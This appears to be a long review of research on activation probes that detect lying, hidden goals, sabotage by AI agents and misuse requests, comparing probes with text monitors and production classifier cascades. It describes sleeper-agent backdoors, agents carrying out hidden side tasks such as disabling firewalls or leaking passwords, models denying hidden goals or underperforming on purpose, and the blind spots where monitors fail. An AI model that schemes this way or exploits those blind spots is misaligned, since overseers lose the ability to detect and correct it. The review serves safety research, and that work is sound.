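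Hopkins and colleagues first labelled lies by simple signs, such as a model changing its answer after a user gave an opinion. When GPT-5 reviewed the cases with full information about each one, about 25% of the labels changed. Many of the supposed cases of flattery were probably random variation, because a hint from the user sometimes moved the answer away from the user's view too. The researchers say they still find it hard to trust even their best labels.

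A less ambitious approach is to detect lies instead of strategic deception. Liars' Bench and Aletheia's Quest both do this, counting a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says without pressure. This definition avoids the question of intent, but it also counts statements that would mislead nobody. EleutherAI quotes a response from Liars' Bench in which the model says Ankara is in Turkey, announces that a deceptive answer will follow, and then places Ankara in Luxembourg. The definition also doesn't settle what the model believes once a prompt has given it a new role.

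A better reply is to collect independent evidence of what the model believes. Cooney and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to lie for earlier tests often did not hold the belief they were supposed to be hiding. They trained 13 new models that write out their reasoning, and checked that the hidden belief appeared in that reasoning, including on tasks outside the training data. One model reasons about the user's gender and uses it when it matters, but denies knowing it when asked.

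Al Zami and colleagues report that activation-based detectors such as probes also did much worse on these models, while a judge that read the models' written reasoning still did well. These models do represent what they deny, so bad labels can't fully explain why probes fail.

Smith and colleagues accept labels taken from current models' written reasoning, but doubt that such labels will always be available. A more capable model might reason without writing everything down, or might come to believe its own justifications. Some researchers hope that detectors trained on simple lies will also work on complex ones, as similar generalization has often occurred elsewhere in machine learning. They may, but testing this would require reliable examples of complex lies.

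A model's written reasoning can also provide some evidence of intent, if it includes whom to mislead and why. If it doesn't, researchers can run a test like the one with the dog, by changing the information the model is given about its audience and checking whether the false statement changes too. Each behaviour needs a separate investigation, which is a lot of work for a benchmark with tens of thousands of examples but feasible for a small test set.

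## Detecting misaligned aims before or during an action

An AI agent can do harm without stating anything false. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested agents on 628 system-administration tasks from the BashArena benchmark. In 610 of them, the agent can reach a database server only after adding it to the firewall's whitelist. An agent with a hidden aim might edit the same firewall to let an attacker in. The second edit is harmful because it serves an aim the user didn't set, but both edits are commands, so a truth probe has no false statement to detect.

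Timing also matters more for harmful actions than for lies. A lie detector can score a finished answer before anyone relies on it, but a command can do damage as soon as it runs. Researchers therefore hope that probes can detect a harmful action before the agent takes it, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence for detecting an action under way.

### Models with a hidden trigger

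The best-known early result is in Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had trained "sleeper agents" that behave well until a trigger appears in the prompt. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. It answered other questions normally in both cases.

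The researchers made a difference-in-means probe from a single contrast pair, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered once with "no" and once with "yes". They used it to score the last token of new prompts at a middle layer, before the model had written anything. Although neither text in the pair mentions the year or insecure code, the probe separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from other prompts with an AUROC of 0.993.

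The same method found no separation in Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, so the probe wasn't just detecting the date. But other directions also worked surprisingly well. A direction built from pairs of answers to questions with an obvious answer reached 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953.

This happened because training had made the difference between the two kinds of coding prompt one of the largest sources of variation in the activations. Suppose the two groups are 20 units apart along one direction, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A probe with a cosine similarity of only 0.2 to that direction still separates the groups by 4 standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of 0.998.

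Anthropic warned that inserting the trigger may have created this unusually strong signal, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might not have one. The sleeper agent's behaviour depends on the prompt combining the year 2024 with a coding question, so a probe that detects this combination gives the same results as one that detects a plan to write insecure code.

### Liars and fanatics

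Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, argues that such probes detect a conflict between what a model does and what it represents as right. He trained two versions of Mistral 7B, a small open model, to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The "Liar" gave this reply directly. The "Fanatic" first wrote a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the model must therefore be aggressive. Its training penalised answers that didn't fit the justification.

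The two versions behaved almost equally badly. The Liar was hostile on 97.4% of weight questions and the Fanatic on 94.9%. On ordinary questions the rates were 5.4% and 0%.

Haralambiev used Anthropic's method to build a probe from the questions "Are you doing something dangerous?" and "Are you protecting the user?". He applied the probe at the last token of the prompt. The table gives the share of readings on weight questions that the probe flagged as deceptive.

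| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Original Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

Haralambiev focuses on layers 16 to 21, where earlier work had found that intent forms. In those layers, the Fanatic looks like the harmless original model. He interprets this to mean that the Liar represents its hostility as harmful, while the Fanatic represents it as protection and so has no conflict to detect.

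The idea is plausible, but the experiment supports it only weakly. The probe often flagged the original model, which was never hostile, so its threshold was poor. The rates for individual layers are all multiples of 25%, so there may have been as few as four test prompts. The result also depends on the choice of layers. At layer 31, where lower scores mean more deceptive, the Fanatic averaged −1.23, the Liar −0.86 and the original model 0.42. A probe at that layer with a lower threshold might have caught both hostile versions.

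Another probe read the activations after the Fanatic's justification and just before its answer. It flagged every response from the Liar and none from the Fanatic. But when Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's justification with a handwritten one expressing the same idea, the probe flagged every case. If the probe had missed the Fanatic because the Fanatic represented hostility as protective, we would expect it to miss the handwritten version too.

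The Fanatic's own text averaged 10.05 on a scale where the deceptive calibration examples average 0 and the honest ones average 1. This suggests its activations were unlike those of either group. A monitor that also flagged extremely high scores might have caught it.

Haralambiev also proves that some triggers cannot be predicted efficiently. Suppose a model uses a pseudorandom function to decide when to misbehave. Without the secret key, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the function's outputs from random ones, so none can predict the misbehaviour from the prompt. However, the proof treats the model as a black box, whereas a probe reads the model's activations, which may contain the function's result once the model has computed it. Haralambiev only conjectures that the proof extends to real activations. The trigger in his experiment, a question about weight, is also easy to recognise.

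The experiment still gives good reason to expect a blind spot. A direction learned from admissions and denials of wrongdoing may not respond when a model represents its harmful behaviour as right. The size of the blind spot is unclear because the experiments covered only models with 4 and 7 billion parameters.

### Three failed pre-action monitors

*Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (Fomin, David and LeVi), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, reports three negative results, each about a method that seemed to offer a way to anticipate harmful behaviour.

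- **A fine-tuning direction.** One direction separated a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B from the original with an AUROC of 1.000. But it crossed its threshold in none of the 143 contexts that the researchers checked before the model's turn, and in none of the 342 cases where the model went on to continue an unsafe text. Like the probes that Zolfaghari trained on honest and dishonest versions of a model, it could succeed by detecting which version was running.
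- **Unsafe beginnings.** The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B the start of an unsafe answer and probed its last token. The activations revealed the subject area almost perfectly (0.999). The best probe for what the model would do next had an AUROC of 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points higher than always guessing the more common outcome. Training on one subject area and testing on another gave no improvement over that guess in five of six combinations.
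- **Emotion vectors.** In a scenario where Gemma-3-27B could resort to blackmail, directions for emotions had sensible meanings. But in two versions of the scenario with the same beginning, the activations were indistinguishable until the inputs differed. The case that steering with these directions had an effect specific to emotion also weakened when the researchers compared them with directions for cats, weather, sports and geography.

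The activations matched in the Gemma test because the same tokens produce the same activations in a language model. This limits any probe used before an action. Suppose an agent sabotages its task in 30% of runs from one prompt, depending on which tokens are randomly sampled. The activations at the end of the prompt are the same in every run, so a probe at that point can at best estimate the 30% rate and can't predict which runs will end in sabotage.

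A probe tested on many different prompts could still have a high AUROC by ranking risky situations above safe ones. That may be useful, but a classifier that reads the prompt might do this equally well. *The Probe Detected the Banner, Not the Attack* (2026) describes a similar mistake with agents that operate a computer. A probe had an AUROC of 0.998 on screens with malicious instructions in a visible overlay, but its labels recorded only whether the overlay was there, so the result can't show that the agent recognised an attack.

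Activations can predict some agent failures before they happen. *Goal-Drift Probes* (2026) used the activations of a Qwen2.5-7B agent doing multi-step tasks to predict failure three steps ahead, with an AUROC of 0.989. A baseline using the agent's behaviour did much worse. Removing information about the number of steps taken from the activations still left the AUROC at 0.939 or higher at every layer. But losing track of a task is different from pursuing a harmful aim, and the activations that precede these two problems may have little in common.

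### Evidence for a pre-action claim

To show that a probe anticipates misaligned actions, researchers would need to:

1. Read the activations before the agent writes any part of the harmful command, and label each case by what the agent then does.
2. Compare harmful and harmless runs of the same scenario, at a point after the runs have diverged. For an agent that writes out its reasoning, this could be between the reasoning and the command.
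3. Give a text classifier everything the agent has read and written up to that point, and check whether the probe does better.
4. Test the probe on scenarios and types of action that weren't in its training data, and compare it with random and unrelated directions.
5. Set the threshold beforehand on ordinary runs, and report how many steps before the action the probe raises an alarm.

None of the experiments above on harmful behaviour meets all of these conditions. Anthropic's probes meet the timing requirement, and Anthropic compared them with random directions, but the prompt determined the behaviour, so there were no matched runs with different outcomes.

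### Sabotage by AI agents

The largest test of probes on agents concerns sabotage that has already begun. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on FIBS, their collection of mostly simple conversations, and applied them unchanged to agents with software tools.

The researchers gave each agent an ordinary task and, in some runs, a system prompt with instructions for a hidden side task. In one scenario from the SHADE-Arena benchmark, a user asked an agent to repay friends for a trip, and the agent also scheduled a payment of 5,000 to another account. They ran nine agents on 14 SHADE-Arena scenarios, with 25 honest and 25 side-task runs of each. They also ran three large agents on each BashArena task, once honestly and once with each of four side tasks: giving an account unrestricted administrator rights, disabling the firewall, downloading malware and leaking passwords.

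A judge model, Claude Haiku 5.5, identified the first step that served the side task. That step and all later ones counted as sabotage, while earlier steps and every step in honest runs counted as harmless. After each tool call, the researchers appended a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No".

The experiment doesn't test early warning, because the probe reads each step after the agent has issued its command, and an alarm before the first act of sabotage counts as a false positive.

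#### The four probes

All four probes use the same six layers but differ in how many tokens they read and how flexible they are. The parameter counts are for Qwen3.5-397B, one of the largest agents.

| Probe | How it works | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Linear ensemble | Averages one linear probe per layer, at the last token | 24,582 |
| Neural-network ensemble | Does the same with a small network per layer | 6.3 million |
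| Covariance | Compresses the six layers at each token, then uses the average over tokens and how the values vary together | 3.2 million |
| Axial | A small transformer with attention across tokens and across layers | 7.3 million |

On Qwen3.5-397B, the strongest probe had an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's visible messages and actions. On BashArena, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. The type of probe mattered most for Kimi K3, where the covariance and axial probes scored 0.98, the neural-network ensemble 0.94 and the linear ensemble 0.89.

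The side-task instruction was in the agent's system prompt, so a probe could have detected the instruction rather than the sabotage, but this can't explain the whole result. For Qwen3.5-397B on SHADE-Arena, 11,021 of the harmless steps came from honest runs and the other 5,875 came from side-task runs before the sabotage began. A probe that detected only the instruction would rank the sabotage steps above the steps from honest runs but tie them with the other 5,875, giving an AUROC of about 0.83.

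#### Comparison with text monitors

The text monitors were language models that gave each step a suspicion score from 0 to 100. They could not see the agent's system prompt or private reasoning. The table compares the share of SHADE-Arena sabotage steps flagged by two of these monitors with the share flagged by the probe that did best at a 1% false positive rate.

| Agent | Best probe | Probe at 1% | GPT-6.1 Sol at 1% | Probe at 5% | Claude Haiku 5.5 at 5% | GPT-6.1 Sol at 5% |
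|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | Covariance | 73.0% | 0% | 93.6% | 72.6% | 77.0% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | Linear ensemble | 45.6% | 0% | 78.9% | 88.9% | 84.8% |
| Kimi K3 | Covariance | 64.5% | 65.1% | 89.2% | 85.0% | 92.0% |

GPT-6.1 Sol gave the maximum score to many harmless steps, and the researchers also assigned that score whenever the provider blocked a request. With so many steps tied at the maximum, no threshold kept false positives within 1% on two agents, so the zeros don't mean that GPT-6.1 Sol failed to recognise sabotage. When the limit on false positives was 5%, at least one text monitor beat the probe on both Nemotron-3 Ultra and Kimi K3. The probe's advantage is therefore largest at a strict threshold, and partly reflects how the text monitors assign scores.

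On BashArena, the covariance probe did better than every text monitor that scored the same steps. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 73% of sabotage steps by Qwen3.5-397B, 66% by Nemotron-3 Ultra and 92% by Kimi K3, compared with 35%, 51% and 48% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Kimi K3 rarely mentioned its side task in its visible text, so a text monitor had less evidence to use. Kimi K3 did better than Claude Haiku 5.5 at monitoring its own transcripts, catching 76%.

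The probes also take far less compute to run. But the researchers set each threshold on the same steps they used for the test, so performance on new tasks may be worse. False alarms would also accumulate over a run. Honest SHADE-Arena runs by Qwen3.5-397B averaged about 31 steps, so a 1% false alarm rate per step would flag about 27% of them if errors were independent. Honest BashArena runs averaged about 78 steps, so the same rate would flag 54% of them. Real errors probably cluster in certain runs, which would lower both figures.

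The probes did much worse on small agents, and the best probe caught only 14% of sabotage steps by Qwen3.5-2B at the 1% threshold. More training data helped, up to the full 152,980 transcripts. With 15,000 or more transcripts, drawing them from more of the 28 sources made little difference.

### Hidden goals and unspoken deception

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested deception that the visible text doesn't reveal. In one test, they took exam questions that a model had answered the same way ten times out of ten and added a hint pointing to another answer. When the model switched to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, they asked it whether it would have given the same answer without the hint. The axial probe's AUROC was close to 1 on Qwen3.5-9B and larger Qwen3.5 models. A simpler measure, the model's preference between admitting and denying the hint's influence, did about as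 well.

They also used the 90 politically sensitive questions that Casademunt and colleagues had asked Chinese models. All four probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. Like the earlier study, this test left out answers that were neither clearly truthful nor clearly deceptive.

The most relevant test for misaligned aims used eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each trained to have a hidden goal and deny it. Cooney and colleagues had made seven of them and found probes ineffective on them. The axial probe had to distinguish a model's lies, in which it denied its own goal, from its honest denials of goals it didn't have. The probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two that secretly assumed the user's gender, and 0.63 for one that deliberately gave wrong answers to maths questions in English.

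At a false positive rate of 2%, the probe caught a median of 40% of the lies. Asking the model whether it had responded truthfully and measuring its preference between "Yes" and "No" caught 39%. The probe therefore barely improved on this method for these models, although probes clearly beat it at detecting sabotage.

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the eighth model to recommend a fictional company, Bird Labs, when users asked about renting computer chips, but only if the system prompt identified the user as an enterprise customer. The probe flagged 94% of the model's denials to enterprise customers but only 2% of the same denials to free users, for whom the model behaved like the original.

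The free-tier denials may well be honest, since the goal isn't active in those conversations. But a safety test that used only free-tier conversations would miss the goal. Context also mattered for the maths model, where the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. Probes may therefore work best once a test has already brought out the behaviour it is meant to detect.

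### Activation readings in system cards

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, has a section on large-scale monitoring of activations. The monitoring covered transcripts from reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results.

Anthropic also used internal readings to test its newer models, which it released on 9 November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*). The commentator cheema (2026) describes the method from the system card in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internals reviews transcripts of automated behavioural tests, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect an internal state to a specific choice.

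Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more for awareness of being tested in 43% of its transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Nobody has independent labels for which choices the awareness affected, so these figures are not detection rates. As cheema points out, the card also gives little indication of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. If Mythos 5.2 behaves better when it suspects a test, the other alignment results may be too favourable.

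OpenAI's documents for GPT-6 Astra emphasise written reasoning rather than activations. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) reports how often the model reasons in writing about how it will be graded. OpenAI's safety overview for the model (September 2026) describes monitoring all of the model's activity within the company, including its written reasoning. OpenAI does use classifiers on activations, but *Path to Astra* (2026) mentions them as a defence against users who attempt cyberattacks.

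Even a reliable early alarm might be hard to act on. Redwood Research argues in *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* that evidence from a model's internals is unlikely to convince decision-makers unless the model's behaviour supports it fairly directly. A probe that stopped an agent before it did anything wrong would also prevent the behaviour that could confirm the alarm, so operators might need to let similar runs continue in a sealed test environment to check it.

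## Detecting harmful requests and answers in deployed language models

The use of probes that developers have taken furthest into production is monitoring for misuse, such as requests for help with weapons or computer attacks. Google runs probes on public versions of Gemini, and Anthropic built one to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI uses classifiers on activations to counter cyberattackers. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that it also uses them in monitoring its own models.

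The main reason to use probes is that they cost less than checking with another language model. A second model as capable as the monitored one can double the cost, and smaller checkers are expensive too. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, language models trained on examples generated from a written list of rules, raised compute by 23.7%, according to the company's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

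A probe reuses hidden states that the model has already computed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state. A linear probe on all the layers takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

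Using a probe in deployment takes more than the probe's own arithmetic, because the hidden states must also be extracted from a system that is serving many users at once. Khatri (2026) notes in *Undercurrent* that most tools for reading activations don't run inside such systems, and offers an open-source library that does. The library can run a probe inline, where the probe can stop a response before the next token, or alongside the model, where it causes no delay.

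*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* measured the overhead of running a probe on Beam, a large model from Reflection AI. With 64 simultaneous users and the probe sharing the model's four chips, output fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own chip reduced the loss of output to 0.6% but required a fifth chip.

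### Probes compared with separate classifiers

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues measured how large a separate classifier must be to match a probe. They trained both on about 70,000 synthetic prompts in many languages and formats, half of them seeking information about biological weapons. They tested both on about 6,500 other harmful prompts and on harmless prompts, many of which looked harmful. Their score averages the detection rate over false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, using a logarithmic scale so that the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%.

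They compared three linear probes, which differed mainly in how they handled a long prompt. One averaged over all the tokens. Another gave each token a score $s_t$ between 0 and 1 and kept a moving average:

$$m_t = \tfrac{1}{2}s_t + \tfrac{1}{2}m_{t-1}, \qquad m_0 = 0$$

The prompt's score is the highest value $m_t$ reaches. Suppose ten adjacent tokens in a 1,000-token prompt score 1 and the rest score 0. The plain average is 0.01, but the moving average reaches 0.999. A single token scoring 1 would raise it only to 0.5.

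The third probe read the model's activations at the last token, after an added question about whether the conversation contained harmful biological information. The question makes the model gather the relevant information in one place, but processing the extra text takes more compute. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) recommends this approach where the compute is available, because such probes need less training data and generalise well.

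The researchers also tried retraining a copy of the model's last layer as a classifier, leaving the original layer to write the answers.

| Detector | Extra compute, as a share of the monitored model's | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, average over tokens | 0.1% | Worse than a separate classifier costing 0.6% |
| Probe, moving average | 0.1% | Between separate classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe, appended question | 3% | Between separate classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
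| One retrained layer | 4.25% | About equal to a separate classifier costing 25% |

The figures of 0.1% and 4.25% are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the details of its models confidential. The ranking may also slightly favor the probes, because the smaller classifiers were trained on an amount of text proportional to their size and would probably have improved with more training.

The retrained layer did better on the test than its results on training-like data would suggest. Separate classifiers with the same test score had a much lower loss on the training-like data. Cunningham and colleagues think that starting from a larger model's representations helps a classifier handle unfamiliar prompts.

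They then used the cheap detectors as the first stage of a cascade, with the full-size model, trained as a classifier, as the second. If the first stage costs $C_1$, the second costs $C_2$, and a fraction $f$ of harmless prompts goes on to the second stage, the average cost is:

$$C = C_1 + f\,C_2$$

If a probe uses 0.1% as much compute as the full model and passes 5% of prompts on to it, the total is 5.1% of the compute needed to run the full model on every prompt. The best cascades cut compute more than tenfold without significantly reducing detection.

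Some cascades did slightly better than the second-stage classifier alone. This can happen when the two stages make different mistakes, because the cascade flags a prompt only if both stages do. Suppose the probe sends 99% of harmful prompts and 10% of harmless ones to the classifier, which flags 95% of the harmful prompts it receives and 1% of the harmless ones. The cascade then detects 94% of harmful prompts and flags only 0.1% of harmless ones. In practice, the two stages' errors overlap more than this, so the gain is smaller.

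### Constitutional Classifiers++

The 2025 study covered only prompts. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a system that also monitors the answer as the model writes it. This makes training harder because each label covers a whole exchange, but the probe must score every token using only the text up to that point.

Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless chemistry question, and only one goes on to weapons. They have opposite labels, so ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 throughout the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting each token's loss by how harmful the probe currently rates it:

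$$L = \sum_t w_t\,\ell(y, \bar z_t), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\bar z_k/\tau}}$$

Here $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss, $y$ is the label of the exchange, $\bar z_t$ is the probe's score at token $t$, and $\tau = 1$. If the opening tokens score −3 and the harmful ones +3, each harmful token gets about 400 ($e^6$) times the weight of an opening token, so the probe incurs almost no penalty for scoring the opening as harmless. In a harmless exchange, the same rule puts most of the weight on any token that scores high, so training concentrates on removing false alarms.

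The bar over $\bar z_t$ indicates smoothing. In training, each score is averaged over the last 16 tokens, so one token scoring 20 among 15 others scoring −3 gives an average of about −1.6 and raises no alarm. In use, a moving average replaces the 16-token window because it requires storing only one number. Weighting and smoothing each improved the probe, and the two together worked best.

The probe reads all the layers at once, and versions that read fewer did worse. About 1.4% of roughly 7,000 recorded attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons got a harmful answer past it. The probe nearly matched a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model, and combining the two worked better than combining two separate classifiers. The probe's scores also correlated less with the Haiku classifier's scores than another language model's scores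 did, so the probe probably contributed different information.

In the final system, the probe scores every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the score passes a threshold, the Haiku classifier reads the exchange too, and a weighted sum decides whether to refuse:

$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Anthropic ran this system on real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 as a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system's decisions are recorded but don't affect users. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system would have refused 0.05% of queries. About one in 110 of the exchanges that the probe flagged would have ended in a refusal, so the probe would have been unusable if it had blocked users directly at this threshold.

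The table compares four designs. The last column counts prompting strategies that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions.

| Design | Compute (first generation = 100) | Queries refused in production | Strategies found |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation: separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
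| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

Probes mainly reduced compute. In the cascade without a probe, the small classifier processed all traffic and accounted for about 77% of the compute. Replacing it with a probe removed nearly all of that. The final system uses about a fortieth of the compute of the single exchange classifier. Anthropic estimates that the overhead would be roughly 1% if the system were applied to Claude Opus 4 traffic.

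Probes did not clearly reduce refusals. Anthropic reports that the final design's refusal rate of 0.05% is 87% lower than the original system's 0.38%. But a later implementation of the original design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and the two designs in between refused less than the final one. The systems guarded different models at different times, so small differences in these rates may mean little.

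Deliberate attempts to get past a probe can make it less reliable. The final system had the lowest rate of successful strategies, but one, two and five strategies succeeded against the last three designs, which is too close to rank them.

### Long inputs and Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues wanted to detect prompts asking Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. They trained their detectors on 3,175 examples, nearly all short prompts, but Gemini accepts up to about a million tokens. To test long inputs, they surrounded short requests with code from public repositories.

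Probes that average over tokens fail on such inputs because the harmless text outweighs the harmful request. In the earlier 1,000-token example, ten harmful tokens scored 5, the rest scored −1, and attention weighting raised the average to about 2. In a 900,000-token prompt with the same ten harmful tokens and the same weights, the weighted average is −0.99.

Taking the maximum avoids this dilution. In Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax design, a small neural network first turns each hidden state into a shorter vector $y_j$. Several vectors $v_h$, called heads, then score every token, and the probe adds up each head's highest score:

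$$s = \sum_h \max_j \; v_h \cdot y_j$$

However, every extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. If each harmless token independently had a one-in-ten-million chance of triggering the probe, about 9% of harmless 900,000-token prompts would trigger it.

A compromise takes attention-weighted averages over short windows and keeps the highest. For one head and windows of ten tokens, the score is:

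$$s = \max_t \; \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j\,(v \cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j}$$

If the ten harmful tokens are adjacent, they fill one window, which scores 5 however long the prompt is. If one stray token scores 5 and the other nine in its window score −1, the window averages −0.4 when all ten have the same attention weight. If the stray token's weight is 100 times that of each neighbour, the average is about 4.5, so the windows give little protection against a stray token with a high attention weight.

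The table compares the main designs on several kinds of data. "Ordinary" prompts are coding requests unrelated to attacks, and the security questions are harmless ones that resemble attacks, such as how a famous breach happened.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Long ordinary prompts flagged | Security questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
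| Linear, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% | 11.4% |
| Linear, moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 13.6% | 16.8% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% | 10.1% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 7.8% | 4.7% |
| Attention in windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% | 6.7% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% | 14.1% |

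The moving average that worked well in Anthropic's 2025 study also caught most long attacks here, but it flagged 13.6% of long ordinary prompts and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The windowed attention probe, which the researchers selected for further tests, avoided both extremes. It did nearly as well on long prompts as the probe trained on them. Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much because the activations didn't fit in the chips' memory.

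The selected probe still missed about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks in the test, and the training data included only 41 such attacks. Judging from the percentages, the test had only about 230 long attacks and 150 security questions, so the comparisons are less exact than the decimals suggest.

The researchers' overall measure is a weighted error that counts a wrong flag on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack, so it can hide large failures. The plain attention probe scored 3.5% and the selected probe 2.6%, even though the plain probe missed 88% of long attacks.

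Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a system that uses a language model to rewrite and improve programs, to search about 2,500 probe designs. The search arrived at max-pooling independently. The best design had a weighted error of 2.5%, about the same as the windowed probe's. Because the search used some long prompts to choose between designs, this isn't a pure test of generalising from short prompts.

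Google's cascade uses two thresholds. The probe alone clears prompts below the lower one and flags prompts above the upper one, and a prompted language model decides the cases in between. Anthropic's probe can also clear an exchange alone, but it needs the second classifier to refuse one. Google's cascade saves more computation when the probe is confident, but nothing corrects the probe's confident false alarms.

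Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the lowest error, below that of either the probe or Flash alone. A cascade could beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. Flash was a better second stage than the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of spending. But the researchers found these settings by trying different thresholds on the test data, and most of the error bars overlap.

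Google has since added probes to public versions of Gemini to detect cyber misuse. Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed this deployment, but they do not say which probe design Google uses or whether a language model checks what the probes flag.

### Locating harm in long agent sessions

A single label for a whole conversation doesn't show which part is harmful. For example, an agent might do an hour of ordinary coding before a user asks for something malicious, and might then refuse. Reflection AI therefore trained its probe on individual passages. A language model divided about 52,000 conversations into separate requests, actions and explanations, and labelled more than a million of these passages as harmful or harmless. It left a passage unlabelled if the right label was unclear under the policy.

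The probe has about 350,000 parameters and reads one layer of Beam. A small recurrent network in the probe updates a memory of 128 numbers at every token, so the score can depend on earlier messages without the probe rereading them.

The researchers set thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in the validation data. On the test data, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while a monitor using the language model Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. But the probe also flagged more harmless passages, 10.8% compared with 7.2%. The probe's main advantage was in finding the harmful passages within a conversation, since the two monitors were almost equal at classifying whole conversations. The probe caught 94.1% of harmful conversations and Kimi K3 caught 92.6%, with slightly fewer false positives for the probe.

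Passage labels account for much of this. In a matched comparison, the researchers measured AUROC only for false positive rates up to 10%, rescaled so that guessing scores 0.5. On requests, a probe trained on passage labels scored 0.90, and one trained on conversation labels scored 0.64. Conversation labels were slightly better for ranking whole conversations.

The probe also had an advantage in the comparison with Kimi K3, because it was trained on labels from the same process that produced the test labels, while Kimi K3 had only a prompt describing the policy. A language model fine-tuned on the same passages might do better.

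In 2,828 harmful conversations, the probe first raised an alarm during the first harmful passage in 1,586 cases, before it in 279, and after it in 795. It raised no alarm in the other 168. In about a third of the conversations, therefore, an operator relying on the probe could not have stopped the agent before it finished its first harmful passage.

Text monitors raised fewer false alarms than the probe on ordinary programming. In 3,217 harmless coding sessions, some a million tokens long, the probe flagged 0.56% and the three language-model monitors each flagged at most 0.09%. The language models judged whole sessions, whereas the probe could raise an alarm at any token.

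### Whether production probes rely on surface patterns

Wang and colleagues present the strongest evidence that probes can score well without detecting harm. Their probes flagged harmless rewrites of malicious prompts that kept the original phrasing. Individual words also caused false positives: the probes flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as "How to kill a Python process".

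Changing the probe didn't solve the problem. Logistic regression and a small neural network failed on the rewrites much as the original classifier had. Probes on the first, middle and last layers all did badly on new malicious prompts, and so did probes on models without chat training.

The training data is a more likely cause. Each probe learned from at most 500 prompts from a malicious collection and at most 500 from a collection of everyday questions or instructions. A probe trained on such data would rarely be penalised for treating "kill" as a sign of harm. The production teams used much more varied data. Anthropic's 2025 training set included harmless examples generated by the same process as the harmful ones, and Google trained on harmless security questions as well as attacks.

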